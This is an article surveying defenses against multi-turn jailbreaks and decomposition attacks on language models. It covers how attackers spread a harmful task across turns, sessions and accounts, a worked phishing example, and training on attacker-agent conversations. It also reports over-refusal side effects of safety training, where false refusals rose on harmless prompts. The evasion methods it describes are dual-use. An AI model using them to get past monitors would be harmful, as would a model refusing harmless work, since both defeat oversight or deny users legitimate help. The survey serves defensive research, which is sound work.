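# Conversation-level defenses against multi-turn and decomposition attacks

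## How attacks are spread over a conversation, and how defenses are measured

Conversation-level defenses are safeguards for large language models that evaluate a whole conversation, or several together, instead of one message at a time. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and often add filters to block what the training lets through. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that much of the research on attacks has studied only single prompts. If a deployed system also checks each message separately, an attacker can exploit this by asking for the prohibited help in pieces.

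Attacks spread over a conversation come in two kinds. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works toward a prohibited answer through a sequence of messages, and the harmless early ones make the later request look like a natural continuation. If the attack works, the transcript contains the prohibited answer. A decomposition attack splits the harmful task into parts that each look harmless. None of the answers has to be prohibited, so even a perfect filter on individual replies may have nothing to block. The harm appears only when the attacker combines the answers, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

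### What the model receives and what a filter reads

An application sends a chat model the dialogue history, meaning all messages and replies so far, with each new message, because the model does not retain them between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless and says developers always send the full history. The exception is message threads, a beta feature that keeps a conversation on the service for a few minutes so that later requests carry only what is new. According to the same documentation, developers can include earlier replies that the model never gave, so a filter applied to these requests reads the history as the caller supplied it. OpenAI also describes each text request as independent and stateless. It offers to store the conversation, but still bills every earlier token (the word fragments that models process) as input at each new turn.

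The model therefore receives the whole conversation every time it replies, while a filter reads only what it is given and programmed to read. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for the web-publishing system Drupal, describes a defect in which two filters receive the complete chat history but evaluate only the last message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software on top of language models, offers the same behavior as an option, on the grounds that checking only the latest user message can improve performance and reduce cost. According to AWS's *Concepts* page, developers using Amazon's filtering service can submit either one message or a whole sequence.

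Some filters take conversation context into account, but papers differ on whether Llama Guard does. Llama Guard is Meta's family of guard models, which are separate models that classify messages, replies or dialogues as safe or unsafe. According to *TRACE* (2026), the original release of Llama Guard 3 scores individual messages and needed new instructions to take the course of a conversation into account. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) lists Llama Guard among the deployed systems that read conversation context. The two descriptions are probably compatible, since a classifier can accept a whole dialogue as input and still have instructions to assess only one message in it.

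### Three ways to spread one task

The simplest way to spread an attack is over the turns of one session. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation with its own context. Because the whole attack is in a single transcript, a defense that reads the transcript has access to all the evidence.

An attacker can also spread the task over several sessions. Starting a new session takes no skill: Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, mention switching threads, opening a fresh chat and moving to another interface. The model starts each session with an empty history, while the user keeps every earlier answer. Isak and Dressman (2026) build their detector in *Magnet* on this asymmetry. The account still connects the sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*,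 describe a defender that relies on a stable identifier to collect a user's past queries, though they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts.

Spreading an attack over many accounts removes that connection too. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers had about thirty targets and used a program outside the model to hand out small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognized the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

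Sun and colleagues distinguish a *linkable group*, a set of requests that the service can tie together through accounts and other metadata, from an *access coalition*, the party that ends up with the answers. The two don't always match, since one attacker may hold a dozen accounts and one shared account may serve unrelated people. The provider therefore observes linkable groups rather than the coalition on which the harm depends.

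Li and colleagues divide attacks somewhat differently, into three kinds: those within a single session, those that run several conversations toward one target and carry lessons from one to another, and those that send parts of the task to isolated sessions. This division doesn't depend on who owns the accounts, but ownership matters a good deal to a defender because the account is often the only link between sessions.

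### The condition for decomposition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the condition formally. Let h be a harmful goal, and let the user split it into k requests, q₁ to qₖ. The requests form a decomposition attack if

⋃ᵢ qᵢ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ means here "suffices to accomplish". Together the requests achieve the goal, and none of them achieves it alone.

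A request can meet this condition by falling well short of the goal and still look alarming enough for an ordinary filter to stop it. The attack poses a new problem only if every part also passes inspection by itself. Sun and colleagues build this requirement into their test cases. They admit a task only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own weaker model cannot complete it without the service, and that weaker model can divide it into two or more requests that a filter ought to allow when each arrives alone. These criteria exclude attackers who never needed the service and attacks that a per-message filter could have handled. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether the parts look innocent by running each subtask through three guard models, without the parent task or the other subtasks, and comparing a sample of the verdicts with human judgment.

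The condition does not depend on sessions or accounts, so the same k requests satisfy it whether they arrive in one chat or through k accounts. The only difference is the defender's chance of seeing them together.

Liao and colleagues add the step that produces the harm. The attacker combines the model's answers x₁, …, xₖ into z = C(x₁, …, xₖ), where the composer C may be a person or another model. The attack succeeds when z falls in a set of forbidden results. Their harmless analogy is a robotics project whose owner asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, and nobody who read only one of them could identify the project. The composition also happens outside the service, where the provider cannot observe it.

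### A phishing campaign, piece by piece

Phishing is fraud by messages that trick people into handing over passwords. In the case that Isak and Dressman use, the requests concern a site migration, an email about a password reset and the tidying of some demonstration content. The results fit together into a page that collects passwords, an email that leads people to it and a link that looks innocent. What each kind of monitor has to go on depends on how the three requests arrive:

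| The requests arrive in | Filter on the latest message | Reader of the whole session | Monitor across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| one session | one routine request at a time | all three requests, in order | all three, in one transcript |
| three sessions of one user | one routine request at a time | one request per transcript | all three, under one account |
| three accounts | one routine request at a time | one request per transcript | all three, under three names and amid everyone else's traffic |

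A monitor that combines each account's sessions without linking different accounts would still receive all three requests together if a user sent them in separate chats, but only one at a time if the user sent them from separate accounts.

A session reader that has all three requests must still work out what they add up to. A monitor across accounts must first find the three among perhaps millions of others, which Liao and colleagues describe as a retrieval problem that precedes the classification problem.

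The same three requests could come from an employee who really is moving a company's website and has to tell colleagues to reset their passwords. The two cases differ in how the answers are used afterwards, which may not be apparent from the text of the requests.

### Where a defense can act

A provider can intervene in five places, the first of which is the model's training. A model trained on examples of such conversations may refuse on its own. It needs no extra input because it already receives the session's history, but it has no access to other sessions unless the service supplies them.

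A second system, outside the model, can classify the traffic. An input classifier can block a request before the model starts to reply. An output classifier can judge what the model actually wrote, but as Sun and colleagues note, the service must either hold the reply until the check is complete or send the beginning before it is checked, with no way to take it back. Exchange classifiers judge the reply together with the conversation that led to it. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

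A defense can also use a linear probe, a very small classifier, to check the model's activations for signs of misuse. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial service do not have.

Session rules apply regardless of content. A provider can cap the number of turns or clear the context so that an attacker has less history to build on.

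Finally, a provider can keep a record at the account level and act on the user. This requires a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier turns, sessions or accounts and uses it in later judgments. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a design in which the monitor reasons over a stored buffer of past queries and responses, and the provider blocks the user once there is enough evidence.

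Pramod and colleagues have a useful scheme for comparing external monitors, in which they define each monitor by what part of the exchange it reads, when it gives a score and how it computes the score. Two monitors can therefore run on the same model and differ only in how much of the conversation they receive. The provider also has to decide whether a high score blocks one message or the whole conversation.

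### How researchers measure the defenses

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited content according to a stated judge. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the judge gives the output at turn t a score s, and the attack succeeds if s reaches a threshold τ at any point within N turns. A more lenient judge, a lower τ or a larger N raises the rate with no change in the model. (This judge is part of the experiment, separate from any monitor the provider runs.) For decomposition attacks, the judge must score the assembled result, but papers differ in how complete it must be. Isak and Dressman award points for each component the attacker has gathered and count half the points as success, whereas Sun and colleagues require every necessary piece, so the two papers' success rates measure different things.

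For detectors there are four possible outcomes. A harmful case may be flagged (a true positive, TP) or missed (a false negative, FN), and a harmless case may be flagged (a false positive, FP) or passed (a true negative, TN). Three ratios follow:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that the detector flags;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags;
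- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.

Recall means little by itself, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so researchers report it at a given false-positive rate. Precision also depends on how common misuse is. Where misuse is rare, most flags can be mistaken even at a low false-positive rate. The F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, also varies with how common misuse is. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score for that reason and report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%.

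All these figures need a unit, because an error rate per message differs from one per conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a conversation counts as flagged if any of its turns is flagged, which *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) calls the any-turn rule. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of n turns has a 0.99ⁿ chance of not being flagged. For twenty turns that is about 82%, so about 18% of such conversations are wrongly flagged. A user who has ten of them has about an 87% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster around certain topics and users, which lowers the 18% and 87% figures, but the gap between the per-message and per-conversation rates remains. The any-turn rule also raises recall, because a long attack gives the filter many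 chances to flag it.

Units can differ even within one evaluation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and they count false positives as the share of benign conversations that contain a refusal. Both choices are reasonable, but neither produces a per-message rate. Results also depend on which harmless requests a test includes. Sun and colleagues separate ordinary background requests from harmless requests for things an attacker would also need. A detector may do well on the background requests but wrongly flag many people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

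Recall counts a flag as a success even if it comes after the harm is done. Some evaluations therefore count only flags raised within the harm window, which runs from the model's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal.

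## Limiting the length of conversations and clearing the context

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, with a limited group of users. Some of the longer conversations soon went wrong. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) mentions researchers and journalists who got the chatbot to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft's explanation was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received. The company thought most users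 would never see the copied tone, because it took a lot of prompting to produce.

On February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the service cleared the context so that the old conversation could not confuse the model. Microsoft based the limits on usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

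Even so, users wanted longer chats back, as Microsoft acknowledged in a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*. The first increase, one extra turn per session, came the following Tuesday (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*). Three days later, ordinary searches stopped counting against the daily total, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). More increases followed in March (Huculak, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023), and another in June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

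| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | OnMSFT |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Tom's Hardware |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Huculak |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| March 27 | 20 | 200 | Huculak |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

Microsoft presented these caps as a way to limit conversational drift, not as a defense against jailbreaks. Its account of Bing's safety measures, *The new Bing* (2023), describes the cap under the heading "Limiting conversational drift", separately from the classifiers and instructions that deal with harmful content and misuse. When Microsoft raised the cap in June, users could return to conversations that had hit the old limit and continue them, according to its *Bing Preview Release Notes*. Microsoft would probably not have allowed this if it had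 been worried about what attackers had built up in those conversations. Drift and misuse are not entirely separate, however, since some of the early testers were deliberately provoking the chatbot.

Microsoft has since renamed the product Copilot. Microsoft (2026) does not list a turn cap among Copilot's safety measures, although it does not claim the list is complete. The company now runs the conversation history through input classifiers and may remind users to take a break.

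### What each measure does to the model's input

With no limit in place, the model's input at turn t consists of the provider's standing instructions p, the earlier user messages u with their replies r, and the new message:

p, (u₁, r₁), …, (uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), uₜ.

A cap of N turns blocks every message after turn N but does not change the model's input up to that point. Under Bing's first cap, the model answered the fifth message with all four earlier exchanges in its context, as it would have without a cap.

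Users who reach the cap usually have to start a new session. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, which covers a short-lived intermediate limit, Bing Chat stopped replying at the cap until the user clicked an icon to start a new chat. The input then contains only p and the new message. This removes whatever the user had established earlier, along with any refusal the model had given. The user can still paste the old answers into the new chat.

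Truncation drops old turns from the model's input and keeps only the most recent ones, so the conversation can continue. The user may not notice, because the whole conversation can remain on the screen. In its 2023 account, Microsoft described the input to Bing's model as the user's prompt, "recent conversation history", the standing instructions and search results, but did not specify how far back the history went.

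A daily limit restricts how many attempts a user can make but doesn't change the model's input. Bing's first limits allowed ten full sessions a day, as did its June limits of 30 turns per session and 300 per day.

These measures also depend on the provider controlling the conversation history, but a developer who calls the model through a stateless interface can shorten, extend or restart that history.

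### Ending a conversation

A provider can also let the model end a conversation because of what has happened in it, regardless of its length. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company gave these two models that ability in August 2025, only in its consumer chat products. Claude may end a conversation as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for its models' possible welfare, but also sees some relevance to safeguards.

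An attacker loses little when a conversation is closed. The user cannot send another message in it but can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows editing so that people do not lose important long-running conversations. The new branch keeps everything before the edited message, so editing removes less context than a forced new session does.

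The trigger also poorly suits multi-turn attacks. Claude ends a conversation when a user persists through repeated refusals, but an attacker who spreads out a request is trying to avoid refusals. Even open provocation may not be enough to trigger the feature. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying to trigger it while the model kept chatting.

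In October 2026 Anthropic added Claude's ability to end abusive conversations to its usage policy, which now prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. The policy calls this ability the "primary enforcement mechanism", according to Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the rule does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. Because the rule targets cruelty, it does not cover people who extract prohibited help politely.

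The feature seems to have spread beyond Opus 4 and 4.1. In a September 2026 post about the newer Claude Fable 5.1, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an answer in which Claude listed rules for ending conversations among the instructions in its context, but a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence.

Providers disagree about whether to stop a conversation when a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Microsoft says that if Copilot's classifiers detect signs of suicidal intent, the system disengages from the conversation and shows crisis resources. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm.

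### Safeguards that weaken with length

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a more serious weakness than Bing's problems, which mostly concerned tone and coherence. OpenAI had learned that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The user need not be trying to defeat the safeguards, so the length of the conversation alone may cause some of the failure.

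OpenAI responded by promising to make its safeguards hold up for longer, not by capping conversation length. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress that October, estimating that OpenAI's latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a test set of long conversations. These were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The figure is OpenAI's own estimate and concerns conversations about self-harm and suicide, so it offers little guidance on how the same models would hold up against a skilled attacker who wants help with a weapon.

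OpenAI published its next update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, in May 2026. The company had trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that emerge during a conversation and to take them into account in later replies. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not report the starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

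### How much history an attack needs

If accumulated context weakens safeguards, capping conversation length should help, but only against attacks that need more context than the cap allows. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much context attacks need. They took conversations in which an automated attacker had succeeded, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies, and a judge scored them.

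Suppose the original attack reached a score v, and its last k messages alone reach a score ṽₖ. The effective horizon H is the smallest k that recovers the original result to within a small tolerance ε:

H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }.

Dividing H by the number of messages in the original attack gives a ratio, which is 1 if the attack needed its whole history.

About half of the conversation history was usually enough for an attack to succeed. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the share of messages needed averaged 0.51, or between two and three messages. In two-turn attacks, it averaged 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. The share for a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so more than half of these attacks worked with the final message alone.

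None of the measured attacks ran longer than five turns, so all of them would have finished within even Bing's strictest limit. A limit would have to be around two or three turns to interfere with them, and some would still succeed.

Wei and colleagues stress that an attacker may have needed the discarded turns to discover the later messages. A very strict cap, like a daily limit, could therefore make an attack slower to develop without making it much harder to repeat. They also found that attacks that had failed at first did better on average when continued from a shorter history than from the complete one, so a forced reset might occasionally help the attacker.

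The study tested successful attacks on only two models, both from Meta's Llama family, and the effective horizon depends on the judge and the tolerance. It also doesn't cover conversations of several hundred messages, where the degradation that OpenAI described is more likely to matter. A cap may well help there, because it stops a conversation before the degradation has gone far, but it is a much weaker defense against someone who plans a short attack.

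Length limits and resets burden the people who most need long conversations. A programmer who has spent forty turns on a bug in a large program must explain the problem again after a reset, and may leave out a detail that mattered. An attacker who pastes the useful answers into the next session loses much less. Resets hinder decomposition attacks least, because the parts do not have to share a context.

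### What the defender loses with the history

Clearing the context also removes evidence. In the phishing case, the three requests look suspicious only together. If a service keeps just one previous turn alongside the new message, no single input contains all three, so neither a model trained to recognize the combination nor a filter that reads the same shortened input can detect it. An open statement of intent can also be lost. Someone who talks about hurting a colleague at turn 2 and asks an ordinary-sounding question at turn 30 will probably get an ordinary answer if turn 2 is no longer in the input.

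OpenAI similarly argues that a conversation may appear benign without the context of earlier ones. To carry some of that context forward, it uses a specially trained model to write safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

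The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note can carry over into a user's unrelated conversations. OpenAI had applied the method only to self-harm and harm to others, and said it might explore biology and cybersecurity later.

A provider can shorten the history the model receives to keep the model coherent and still give a monitoring classifier the full transcript, though this takes more compute. Copilot may already work this way. Microsoft sends "conversation history" through its input classifiers, and the models reply based on "recent conversation history", but the company does not specify how much of the conversation either receives.

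## Training the model on conversations written by attacker agents

A model that receives the whole conversation may still comply with the harmful request at the end. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the safety training datasets of the time, which mainly paired one question with one answer. They contained many refusals of an opening message but few at the fifth turn, after four friendly exchanges. Several research groups have therefore trained models on entire attack conversations, with a safe reply in place of the harmful one.

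Writing such conversations by hand is slow and expensive, so most of these groups use an attacker agent, a language model that conducts the attack automatically. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an early one on 38,961 conversations in which human testers had tried to provoke unsafe replies. It learned to write the testers' side of the conversation rather than the assistant's side, which chat models normally learn.

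### From a harmful goal to a training example

The process starts with a list of harmful goals. Ren and colleagues took 600 from an existing safety dataset, excluding any that overlapped with HarmBench, their test benchmark. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) combined five public collections and kept 2,073 of the 3,740 goals after removing duplicates and poor entries.

The attacker agent then pursues each goal in a conversation with the target model, usually for up to five turns. Guo and colleagues' agent reads each reply before it writes the next message. *RED QUEEN* (2024) uses a simpler approach without an agent. It develops 40 scenarios and combines them with harmful actions from 14 categories to produce 56,000 conversations.

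A judge, usually another language model, scores the target's replies. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o, which gives 1 point for a refusal and 5 for full compliance. Harm begins at t*, the first turn when the score reaches the threshold τ.

The threshold affects which reply the researchers correct. In their evaluations, Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a reply scores 5 points, although on their scale a 4-point reply already contains clearly prohibited material. A pipeline that used the same threshold to build training data would leave 4-point replies uncorrected.

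Researchers replace the harmful reply at turn t* with a safe one. Ren and colleagues insert a refusal. *RED QUEEN* uses safe replies from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than most of those trained this way. Guo and colleagues at first have the target model revise its own reply under a safety instruction. The training example leaves out the later turns, because the user's messages there respond to the reply that was replaced. It consists of the context c, which is everything up to and including the user's message at turn t*, and the safe reply y⁺. Preference training also uses the original harmful reply, y⁻.

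The last step is to add harmless dialogues. If every long conversation in the training data ended in a refusal, the model could do well in training by refusing whatever comes late in a conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original recipe mixes one part of Ren and colleagues' data with two parts of UltraChat, a collection of ordinary dialogues. That would mean adding about 3,360 ordinary dialogues to Ren and colleagues' 1,680 attack conversations.

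But ordinary dialogues rarely come near a dangerous subject, so they don't help the model much with difficult cases. *TRACE*, which also trains the model to write out a judgment before it answers, adds 600 sensitive but harmless conversations to 4,000 attacks and 2,400 ordinary dialogues. To make each one, the researchers take a question that sounds harmful but that a model should answer, then generate up to three earlier turns that gradually lead up to it. These conversations escalate like attacks but end in a legitimate request, so the model cannot treat escalation alone as a reason to refuse.

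### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the safe reply. Let π(y | c) be the probability that the model gives reply y in context c. Training reduces the loss

L = −log π(y⁺ | c),

averaged over all examples, and so makes the safe reply more likely in that context. The harmful reply does not appear in the formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

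Ren and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Their attacker agent, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker), succeeded on 78% of HarmBench goals before the model was fine-tuned on the multi-turn data and 32% afterward. Two defenses that don't train the model, one of which rephrases the user's input, reduced the rate only to 54%.

Ren and colleagues also used the same data with circuit breakers, a training method that works on the model's internal representations instead of its wording. The attack success rate fell to 16.5%, compared with 28% for circuit breakers trained on single-turn data. The training method mattered at least as much as the multi-turn data, since circuit breakers with single-turn data did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning with multi-turn data. They acknowledge that their fine-tuning made the model somewhat less helpful, and suggest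 that reinforcement learning with a reward for each step of the dialogue might balance safety and helpfulness better.

### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both replies. The model learns from triples (c, y⁺, y⁻), and the loss over a dataset D of such triples is

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | c) / π₀(y⁺ | c)) − log (π(y⁻ | c) / π₀(y⁻ | c)) ] ).

The terms are:

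- π, the model in training, and π₀, a frozen copy of it from before the training;
- π(y⁺ | c) / π₀(y⁺ | c), the factor by which training has made the safe reply more or less likely, with the same ratio for the harmful reply;
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1;
- β, a constant that controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before further changes bring little benefit. A smaller β allows more movement.

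Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the harmful one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. This is still far from the minimum of 0, so training keeps raising the probability of the safe reply relative to the harmful one.

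The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the harmful reply's probability falls by a larger factor. A low loss means that the harmful reply has become less likely relative to the safe one, but it does not guarantee that the model will give the safe reply.

The dataset in *RED QUEEN*, called Red Queen Guard, contains about 11,200 preference pairs, or 20 successful attacks for each combination of scenario and category. The researchers trained three Llama 3.1 models on it and tested them on 5,539 held-out conversations. Training reduced the attack's success rate from between 20% and 50%, depending on the model, to about 1% or less.

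The effect depended on what else was in the training data. The attack success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 37.9% to 1.3% with Red Queen Guard alone, but only to 26% when the researchers added 11,500 pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. *RED QUEEN* suggests that the human ratings lacked a consistent standard of safety and that the two datasets had conflicting objectives.

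Preference training can also make a model refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues collected 3,808 single questions to which Zephyr-7B-beta, another small open model, had given unsafe answers, and added them to about 62,000 ordinary preference pairs. The retrained model resisted their multi-turn attacker better, even though the added data contained only single questions. But adding this safety data, equal to about 6% of the original set, raised the model's false refusals from 2.8% to 16% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues considered this acceptable because GPT-4 refused 13.2% of the same prompts.

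*RED QUEEN* tested for side effects with MMLU-Pro, which measures reasoning, and AlpacaEval, which measures instruction following. The scores barely changed, but neither test is designed to detect false refusals, so an increase in them like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could have gone unnoticed.

### Training the attacker and the target in turn

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the target learns to refuse most of them, so Guo and colleagues train both the attacker and the target over three rounds. In each round, the attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations with the target, which also receives 1,000 harmless prompts. Both models are then trained on the results before the next round.

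The attacker begins as a copy of Zephyr-7B-beta that the researchers fine-tuned on sample attacks. They generated 400 samples and compared different subsets. The 100 least similar to each other gave the best combination of strength and variety after a round of training. During the rounds, the attacker trains with the DPO loss and earns rewards for drawing out unsafe replies and for varying its approach. Rewarding variety matters for the defense because an attacker that kept repeating one successful approach would produce repetitive training data.

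The target's training differs from ordinary DPO in how it judges a reply. At a turn where the target went wrong, Guo and colleagues take two alternative replies, r and r′, and let the conversation continue from each until it ends. A reward model then scores the two finished conversations for both safety and helpfulness. With s as the history up to that turn, π₀ as the model at the start of the round, and R and R′ as the two final scores, the loss for each pair is

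L = ( (1/η) [ log (π(r | s) / π₀(r | s)) − log (π(r′ | s) / π₀(r′ | s)) ] − (R − R′) )².

The loss is zero when the bracket equals η(R − R′). If one reply leads to a much better ending, the model learns to favor it strongly. If the two endings are equally good, training doesn't change the relative probability of the two replies, so a refusal that doesn't improve the ending gains no advantage. The constant η sets how much the model changes for a given difference in reward. Ordinary DPO uses only which reply is better, not how much better it is.

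Letting conversations run to the end takes extra computation. Guo and colleagues report that their method uses 2,158 tokens, about a fifth more than the 1,792 used when training on the last turn only.

The final attacker's success rate against Zephyr-7B-beta fell from 74.5% to 42.5% after the first round of training, 30.5% after the second and 23.5% after the third. The attacker also improved. Its average success rate rose from 58% after one round to 64% after three, measured on six other models or untrained versions of the targets. These results do not show how well the final target would resist an attacker trained against it, because both models learn from the same conversations and the final attacker had trained only against earlier versions of the target.

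The training also improved safety on single questions. On the BeaverTails benchmark, the share of harmful replies from Zephyr-7B-beta fell from 24.5% to 11.5%. *MTSA* reports conflicting effects on false refusals. Its main results show the XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231, where lower is better, but the text gives a 5.62% rise in the false refusal rate.

### Five datasets compared

Two more datasets appeared in 2025. According to *TRACE*, XGuard-Train contains 30,000 conversations in 13 risk categories. The developers of X-Teaming, an attack system in which separate agents plan the attack, write the messages and check the results, created it. According to He and colleagues, MUSE-D starts from successful attacks by an agent called MUSE-A. It takes the final harmful turn of each attack and risky intermediate turns that MUSE-A found by searching many possible continuations. A model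 then reflects on the original replies and writes safer ones.

| Dataset or method | Attack conversations | Reply that researchers correct | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack data (2024) | 1,680, from one attacker agent | the first harmful one | supervised |
| Red Queen Guard (2024) | 11,200, from 40 scenarios | apparently the last one | DPO |
| XGuard-Train (2025) | 30,000, from a team of agents | unsafe replies to the attack | supervised |
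| MTSA (2025) | new ones in each round, from an attacker that improves | harmful ones, with alternatives judged by how the conversation ends | three rounds, with a reward for the final outcome |
| MUSE-D (2025) | successful attacks by one agent | the final harmful one and risky earlier ones | DPO |

The entry for Red Queen Guard is an inference. The researchers gave the model a complete conversation and judged its answer, so the safe and harmful replies in each pair probably both belong to the last turn.

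The number of conversations is a poor guide to how varied the attacks are. Red Queen Guard has nearly seven times as many as the ActorAttack data, but each of its 40 scenarios accounts for 280 of them. Only three of the five projects have reported effects that fit a simple before-and-after comparison:

| Training | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
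| ActorAttack data, supervised | Llama 3 8B | 78.0% | 32.0% | some loss of helpfulness |
| Red Queen Guard | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 27.8 to 26.0 |
| Red Queen Guard | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 34.9 to 36.8 |
| Red Queen Guard | Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | 32.0 to 32.1 |
| MTSA, three rounds | Zephyr 7B | 74.5% | 23.5% | 78.4 to 77.5 |
| MTSA, three rounds | Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 24.0% | 71.4 to 70.2 |

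Each project tested its defense with its own attack, and the attacks differ in strength and variety, so these figures do not show which dataset is best. Red Queen Guard's rates may be very low because its attack is easy to recognize after training. The AlpacaEval scores are comparable only within a project. The models are also old, and most were small even at the time of the experiments.

### Which turn to correct

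The simplest method is to correct only the last reply, the one that completes the harm. Guo and colleagues object that harm accumulates over a conversation, so training on the last turn alone generalizes poorly. In use, the model writes every reply, and its earlier replies help shape the conversation that leads to the last turn. Training only on final replies does not teach the model how to keep the conversation from reaching that point.

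A refusal at the end of the conversation may also come too late. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that models' safety scores typically hold steady for three or four turns and then drop sharply. By then the attacker may already have most of what they need. Ren and colleagues move the refusal forward to the first harmful reply, but this depends on the judge finding a reply that is harmful on its own, and the replies leading up to it remain uncorrected.

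MUSE-D also corrects risky intermediate turns. He et al., who propose a competing method, argue that it treats these turns too uniformly and often replaces the original answer with something close to a refusal. That may improve safety, but it makes the model less helpful when a request is only potentially risky. In the phishing case, refusing to write the password-reset email would stop the attacker but would also deny help to employees who need to announce a real reset.

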